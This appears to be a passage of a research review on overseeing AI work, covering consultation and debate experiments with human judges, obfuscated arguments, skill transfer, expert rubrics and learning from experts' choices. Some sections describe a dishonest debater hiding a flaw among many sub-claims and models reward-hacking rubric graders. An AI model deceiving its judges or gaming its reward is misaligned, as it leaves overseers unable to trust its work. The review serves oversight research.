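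Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the AI is right on 70% of any set of questions. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the AI's answers for the rest, together they score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. That is nine points more than the AI alone, even though the person never evaluated the AI's answers. If the AI's accuracy rises to 98%, the advantage shrinks to 0.6 points.

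### Two tests of open consultation

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options and an answer key.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, gave a probability for each answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave a new probability. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. The researchers had collected its initial answers beforehand, and it was correct on three of the four questions. Before the chat, half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options, roughly a one-round debate.

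| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People before the chat | 55% |
| After the chat, without arguments for both sides | 69% |
| After the chat, with arguments for both sides | 73% |
| Accepting the AI's initial answer every time | 75% |

People learned a lot from the AI but would have been slightly more accurate if they had always accepted its first answer. When that answer was wrong, they still ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. The overall accuracy implies that when it was right, they ended up wrong about 18% of the time. Because the AI's first answer was right three times as often as it was wrong, people lost more correct answers than they gained.

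Even the 38% figure overstates how well participants oversaw the AI, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI simply gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, the person caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Those 40 cases show real oversight, but a more capable AI may contradict itself less, and a deceptive one could deliberately avoid it.

The arguments for both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the AI's initial answer was wrong and did not detectably reduce it when the answer was right. That analysis was unplanned, so the result is best treated as a promising lead. Telling participants about a possible bonus for good questioning had no clear effect.

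The second experiment gave people far better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to look into.

The group with the research questions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%. A separate group of ten people without AI also scored 73%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the AI's research questions were likely to help a non-expert, so this was a weak version of the method.

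More worryingly, researching a question made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In one question, two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed by one word. Someone could look up all the words the translations shared, find that the AI had translated them correctly, and trust its conclusion more without learning anything about the one that differed.

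That explanation is plausible, but the misleading material may also have been on the web already. GPT-4 learned from a lot of online text, so the questions it got wrong may be ones where a quick search also leads to the wrong answer.

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain these results well. Lojban has a published grammar, and the law questions had answers that experts could verify. Two of the ten people working without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had its help, so a non-expert with a search engine could evidently find the answers. (Two others working without AI scored 50% and 58%.) People failed to beat simple deference on fairly codified material, which counts against both the codifiability hypothesis and these methods.

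### Newer debates with human judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts for five experiments on little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life. The participants first said which of two statements they believed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

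Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy with an assigned side. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but it started from below 50%. The debate percentages imply a sample of 92, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points, so judges may have been barely better than chance even after the debate. The gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

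Across the debates, including those followed by a group discussion, judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Adding up individual votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not help.

AI judges reacted differently. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Experiments with AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people.

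Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges. They had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as padding its argument, adding jargon or including a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

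Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were easier. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. This fits the idea that debate works best when the deciding facts are easy to state, although a story with an obvious physical clue would also produce this pattern.

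Other evidence suggests that an argument can persuade people for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on the answers' length, formality and number of citations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's opinions on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite human debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. The policy questions had no answer key, so this result doesn't show that the AI misled anyone. But it does mean that a judge can't treat being persuaded as good evidence of being right.

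Every one of these debate experiments that measured accuracy used questions with set answers: the facts of a story, the culprit in a mystery, or statements the researchers wrote. None tested human judges on uncodified expert work.

### Debating a story and debating a proposal

Suppose two AIs have read a novel that the judge hasn't, and they disagree about why a captain turned the ship around. The first says the fuel was low and quotes the engineer's warning. The second says the captain had received a secret message and quotes a line about a radio. Software can confirm that both lines are in the book. If the radio scene takes place after the ship has turned, the first AI can quote the passage that shows this, and the second, which is lying, has to explain it away. The judge can follow this without literary taste, and the book contains everything that could settle the dispute.

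Now suppose the AIs debate which of two research proposals to fund. One argues that proposal A is more original, and the other that proposal B is more likely to work. They can quote the proposals, but an applicant's claim that their own idea is original is weak evidence. They can cite earlier papers, but the judge must still decide whether a similar experiment from 2019 makes the new one redundant. The judge can't look up the answer in any document, because nobody has done the research yet.

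The second debate could still be useful. If proposal B has no control group, or its budget omits the main instrument, the opposing AI can point this out and the officer can check. An experienced scientist might also recognise that an objection is important without being able to say why. Debate may therefore be good at eliminating badly flawed proposals but much worse at choosing between two sound ones.

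Debate could even make a panel worse at choosing between projects. Suppose the members' unspoken sense of which project is promising is a better guide than anything they can state. A debate would then draw their attention to budgets and sample sizes, and the proposal with the most defensible paperwork would tend to win. This is a guess, because nobody has tested it with human judges, and the results would be hard to score.

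### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A judge doesn't have time to read a very long argument, but in theory a debate can shorten it. If two debaters disagree about a chain of 1,000 steps, the critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the part of a debate a judge has to inspect can be very small, even for complex problems.

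This works only if the critic can find the mistake. A dishonest debater may prevent that with an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into parts so that exactly one is wrong and neither side can work out which (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025).

For example, the number 8,051 is not prime, because it equals 83 × 97. A debater who says it is prime could divide the numbers from 2 to 89 into short ranges and claim that each contains no factor. Only the claim about the range containing 83 is false, and anyone can find it by trial division. For a number hundreds of digits long, a quick test can still show that it isn't prime, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater then knows that one of the claims must be false but can't tell which. If there are 1,000 claims and the judge checks one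 at random, the judge has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one.

The judge can't take the honest debater's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. An expert who senses that a proposal is bad but can't say why is in a similar position to the honest debater.

In the proposed remedy, the critic estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the wrong one. With 1,000 equally suspicious ranges, it can give each a 99.9% chance of being right. The other debater then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this way without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. That condition may fail for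 arguments in which a single weak step invalidates the conclusion. The proof also concerns idealised debaters and judges, so it doesn't measure how well people would do.

Another idea is to shorten the evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new results, chosen so that a second AI can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about. But if the original studies share a mistake, a faithful condensation will probably contain it too.

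Long arguments are dangerous when many of the steps need human judgement, but length isn't a problem in itself. The proof checker examined every step of the enormous Riemann proof, so it would have caught any bad step.

### Training on what people can check

Developers could also avoid judging the hard work by training an AI on tasks people can check, such as mathematics and code, and relying on its good performance to carry over to tasks people can't check.

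Some evidence is encouraging. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models learned useful abilities from labels produced by weaker models. The character training that Kutasov and colleagues tested also carried over to quite different situations, though only to behaviour the researchers could check.

The evidence on skill is less favourable. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training with a verifier and training with a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. On open-ended tasks, the gains from the verifier levelled off whatever questions the models practised on, and further gains needed a reward model. Skills carried over much better in the opposite direction. Practising on ordinary chat with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. These were small models that answered without extended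 reasoning, so the results may not apply to the best current ones.

Skills can fail to transfer even between checkable tasks. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO, a standard training method, improved models on one set of programming problems but not on other sets. The gains from methods that learned mainly from failed attempts did carry over. That makes sense if a failed test is better evidence than a passed one, as METR's maintainers also found. So how well skills transfer depends partly on how developers use the verifier, and better methods may improve transfer.

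Current models are good at some work that no program can check, such as writing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this is weak evidence for generalisation, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers train models on those judgements. Research taste is a harder test, and even the best model in TASTE fell well short of experienced researchers.

Nobody can measure how well a skill has carried over to a task they can't judge. One proposed solution uses tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't, and tests whether training that needs only non-experts' verdicts produces work the experts approve of. Another uses research finished after the model's training data ends. An AI could rank old proposals, and the published results would show how good its choices were, but only for the proposals that somebody funded.

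## Turning expert judgement into written criteria

People can change how codifiable a task is. If a law firm's partners have never said what makes a good memo, the firm could ask them to spend a month writing it down, and junior lawyers could then use the result to check an AI's memos. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that reliable AI depends on this kind of work. They say that AI models learn both good and bad habits from undocumented reasoning in their training data. If someone set that reasoning out as explicit claims, with evidence and a record of who had approved them, it would become practical for people to check it. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. Most of the measurements come from rubrics.

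### Building a rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for law and finance. First, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions of the kind they or their clients actually ask.

The experts then listed 10 to 30 criteria for each question. Each criterion had to cover one thing, contain everything a grader needs to apply it, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on.

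Experts who can't list their criteria can often compare examples. Li and Zhao describe a 1950s method in which the psychologist George Kelly showed people three things and asked how two of them were alike and different from the third. A law firm partner who can't define a good memo may notice that two of three memos answer the client's question and the other only surveys the law.

The next step is to weight the criteria. PRBench's experts gave each one a whole number from −10 to 10, using negative numbers for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

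Experts accepted most of the criteria as valid but often disagreed about whether an answer met them. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria, but when two experts graded the same answers, their agreement was only 0.589, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the answers met about half of the criteria, that means the experts agreed about 79% of the time. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that experts who shared a written rubric applied different unstated assumptions and thresholds.

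The last step, revising the rubric after it fails, never really ends.

### A memo with full marks

Suppose a client wants to end a supply contract because three deliveries came late. The firm has an AI write two memos and scores them on five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes the termination clause | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists the late deliveries with dates | 4 | Yes | Yes |
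| Cites relevant court decisions | 5 | Yes | No |
| Estimates the damages the client could claim | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives a clear recommendation | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **20** | **20 (100%)** | **12 (60%)** |

Memo A recommends ending the contract today. But the two companies later signed an amendment that gives the supplier 30 days' written notice to fix any problem, so a client who followed memo A would break the contract. Memo B accounts for the amendment and recommends sending the notice. A partner would reject memo A and accept memo B, despite the scores.

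The missing criterion is "checks whether any amendment changes the right to terminate". If its weight is 10, memo A gets 20 out of 30 (67%) and memo B gets 22 (73%). A weight below 8 would leave memo A ahead.

In the next case there is no amendment, but the client's warehouse manager once emailed the supplier saying late deliveries were fine. A memo that misses the email can score 30 out of 30. The firm could add a criterion about emails, but the next case may involve something else the criteria don't cover. It could instead write "considers everything that affects the right to terminate". That covers both cases, but only someone who already knows what to look for can apply it, which is the old problem of needing know-how to read a codebook.

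Adding criteria also reduces each one's share of the marks. If the rubric grows until the weights total 150, a memo that misses the amendment loses only 7% of the marks. It would be better to fail any memo that misses the amendment, no matter how many court decisions it cites well.

Li and Zhao give a formula that helps with deciding when to stop. If *T* cases in a row reveal no new factor, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next case reveals one is below

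1 − 0.05^(1/*T*)

After 100 memos that expose no gap, the upper limit is about 3%, so a firm that writes 1,000 memos a year could still have about 30 that do. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, the mix of work stays the same, and people report the failures they see.

### What the large rubrics achieved

HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric benchmark for medical conversations, is much larger than PRBench. It has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians were involved.

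*MeditronFO* (2026) uses the part of HealthBench in which several physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. It scores each physician against the others using macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians scored 0.672, and an AI grader, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698. In PRBench, too, the best AI graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Rubrics therefore let people hand a lot of grading to an AI, but these figures don't measure whether a high-scoring answer is safe to act on.

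Breaking a vague standard into small questions can greatly increase an AI grader's agreement with experts. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an AI graded health advice, and its agreement with a panel of six experts was 0.431 when it used broad principles and 0.787 when it answered specific yes-or-no questions. The study measured agreement on each criterion separately, so it couldn't show whether the list left out an important question.

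*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that scores come out too high when the same model writes the criteria and applies them. It cites *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark for science and business tasks whose 38 experts were not allowed to use language models.

### When an AI trains on the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. The models learned to exploit both the grader and the rubric.

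With a weak AI grader, the training score rose quickly, but much of the gain did not reflect better answers. In medicine, three stronger AI judges reviewed the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. They unanimously rejected 39% of them early in training and 65% by the end. The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. In the legal example, it might accept a memo that mentions the amendment without working out what the change means for the client.

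A stronger grader kept the share of false credits between 15% and 21%. The model trained with it kept improving on HealthBench, which wasn't part of its training, until training ended. The model trained with the weak grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. Better grading therefore led to real progress, at least as measured by physicians' criteria.

But the rubric itself was still exploitable. The three strong judges preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

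The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues show only a correlation, and all of their judges were AIs, which may have been too hard on long answers.

Researchers are trying to fix these problems. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's mistakes during training to rewrite and reweight the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. It also measures gaming by comparing the training grader with a stronger one. Both graders apply the same criteria, so the comparison can show that the training grader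 is easily fooled, but not that the rubric is missing a criterion.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The best evidence about human judges comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate on qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the results. On some tasks a lawyer scored each document with a rubric written by legal experts, and on others the lawyer chose the better of two documents.

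| | With the rubric | Choosing between two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better document ranked higher | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' verdicts | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The last row overstates the gap for a single overseer. There were about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 independent lawyers are each right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, but a firm that asks only one of them will get the right answer 67% of the time.

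Even so, lawyers with the rubric did only slightly better than chance. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the better and the worse document got the same mark, so the criterion did not help tell them apart. In some of these ties both documents had earned the points, and in others both had missed them.

Lawyers judging without the rubric succeeded partly by favouring longer documents, which were usually better. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, the preference for the excellent ones shrank a lot. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applies to the whole experiment, lawyers would have been right only about 56% of the time without that cue, which is close to the rubric's 54%. However, length may have raised the rubric scores too, and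 longer legal documents may be more thorough.

Tacit knowledge may not explain the rest, because the advantage of choosing was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who presumably have the most of it. Choosing between two documents may just be easier than marking one. It also doesn't establish whether a memo is usable, since the better of two can still be unusable, and a partner with a single memo has nothing to compare it with.

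### A model of the partner's choices

Instead of writing criteria, the firm could record which memos its partners choose and train a model to predict the choices. A common method gives each memo a score *r* and fits the scores so that

chance that the partner prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If memo B scores 2.1 and memo A scores 1.0, the model predicts that the partner will choose memo B 75% of the time. With enough examples, the model might learn to give lower scores to memos that miss an amendment, even if no partner mentioned amendments. In Spangher and colleagues' data, models trained on people's choices usually predicted those choices better than written criteria did.

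The model will also learn any other feature that correlates with the choices. Trained on the choices in JudgmentBench, it could easily learn to score long memos higher. An overseer who sees only a score of 2.1 can't tell whether the memo got it for finding the amendment or for being nine pages long. With a rubric, the overseer can at least see that memo A got five marks for court decisions, and object.

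The overseer can investigate the model without reading its weights by padding a memo with irrelevant paragraphs, or deleting the one about the amendment, and seeing how the score changes. This is useful, but it only tests for problems somebody has thought of, such as higher scores for longer memos. Although the overseer no longer has to write a complete list of criteria, they would need a complete list of possible flaws to test the model fully.

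Mistakes are also easier to undo in a rubric than in a model's weights. If a partner turns out to have misunderstood a point of law, the firm can delete the criterion she wrote. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, explain that nobody can reliably separate out one person's contributions once training has absorbed them.

The firm could score every memo both ways and have a partner read the ones on which the two methods disagree. These would include memos A and B, and the partner would find the missing criterion by reading them. The partner should also read a few of the other memos, because both methods may miss the same flaw.

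### Learning from what experts do

An AI may be able to find the criteria that experts can't state. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write down how expert tutors think, based on 320 conversations in which a pupil made a mathematical mistake, along with replies by novice and expert tutors. They compared the result with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had produced from interviews with four expert tutors.

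People who had never tutored mathematics then replied to pupils' mistakes. On a ten-point scale, those with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 below, and those with the AI's guide scored 0.09 above, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that experts' behaviour can contain advice they leave out of interviews. The advice the AI added was fairly simple, though. Its guide told tutors to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and it clearly beat the interview guide on how caring the replies were, but not on how useful they were. An AI did the scoring, although its scores correlated well (0.71) with those of experienced tutors. Replies that GPT-4o wrote using its own guide scored higher than the experts' replies, which suggests that the scale rewards phrases like "Good try" rather generously.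 The method also needed a capable model and more than a handful of examples. The novices wrote replies rather than judging them, so the study doesn't show whether the guide would help them spot a bad reply by an AI.

Another approach is to let the AI learn from corrections. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an AI first watches a professional, then drafts work that the professional reviews in full. It gains independence on each skill as corrections become rarer, if a person approves. Weber and Taneja admit that complacent reviewers also make fewer corrections. If an AI makes mistakes in 9% of its drafts and the reviewer catches a third of them, the correction rate is only 3%. They recommend planting errors to check whether reviewers catch them.

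They also acknowledge that different lessons can fit the same examples, a problem character training shares. A lawyer who checks for amendments in ten supply contracts may do so for every contract, or only because this client is disorganised. The AI can't distinguish these explanations until it sees a case where they lead to different actions. Their pilot used an AI judge and 40 to 60 prompts per condition, so it provides little evidence that the method captures a professional's judgement.

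### Why experts might keep quiet

An associate whose main value to the firm is spotting hidden amendments has a reason not to teach an AI to do it. Ekelhart and colleagues describe an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer-support workers. It raised productivity by 15% on average across more than 5,000 workers, and novices gained the most. The company benefits, but the most skilled workers may reasonably wonder what they gain.

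Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested whether such worries affect what people share. They had 61 professionals handle simulated problems in human resources, marketing, sales or management, then decide whether their employer could reuse what they produced. Participants were less willing to let AI systems reuse it than to let human colleagues do so, and they mentioned losing control and being replaced. They expected to be more willing if they received credit and kept some control. Nobody's job was at stake in the simulation, so people might hold back more at work.

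According to *Hivemind* (2026), people usually don't share what they know because they are busy, nobody asks, or they don't realise who would benefit. A firm can fix much of this by setting aside time to interview them.

Deliberate silence is worse for oversight because it can make a rubric look finished. Li and Zhao point out that employees may stop reporting failures if the record includes their names and managers can use it against them. The firm would then see 100 memos in a row with no new problem reported and conclude that its criteria were nearly complete. They suggest considering whether to keep learning records separate from performance reviews.

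### More agreement, or more accuracy

Suppose reviewers must accept or reject 100 memos. Without a rubric, each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. With a rubric, each reviewer independently reaches the verdict the rubric implies 97% of the time. But that verdict is wrong for 20 of the memos because the rubric doesn't mention amendments. Adding a criterion for amendments reduces that number to 5.

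| | Two reviewers agree | Each reviewer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 68% | 80% |
| Rubric without the amendment criterion | 94% | 78% |
| Rubric with the amendment criterion | 94% | 92% |

Both rubrics produce the same agreement, so a firm that measured only agreement couldn't tell that one makes reviewers slightly less accurate and the other makes them much more accurate.

A written criterion makes oversight more accurate when it points to something reviewers can check but would otherwise forget, judge inconsistently or not know to look for. "Is there an amendment?" is one such criterion, and it probably helps a junior lawyer more than a partner. Written criteria tend to make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate when the rubric omits what decides the case, or when reviewers settle on an easy substitute, such as using a confident tone to judge whether a document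 "shows sound commercial judgement".

To find out which has happened, the firm has to compare the reviewers' verdicts with evidence that didn't come from the rubric. A reasonable start is to have a partner judge a sample of memos without seeing the scores. A record of which advice later turned out to be wrong would be better, although disputes are an imperfect guide, because some bad advice never leads to one and some good advice does.
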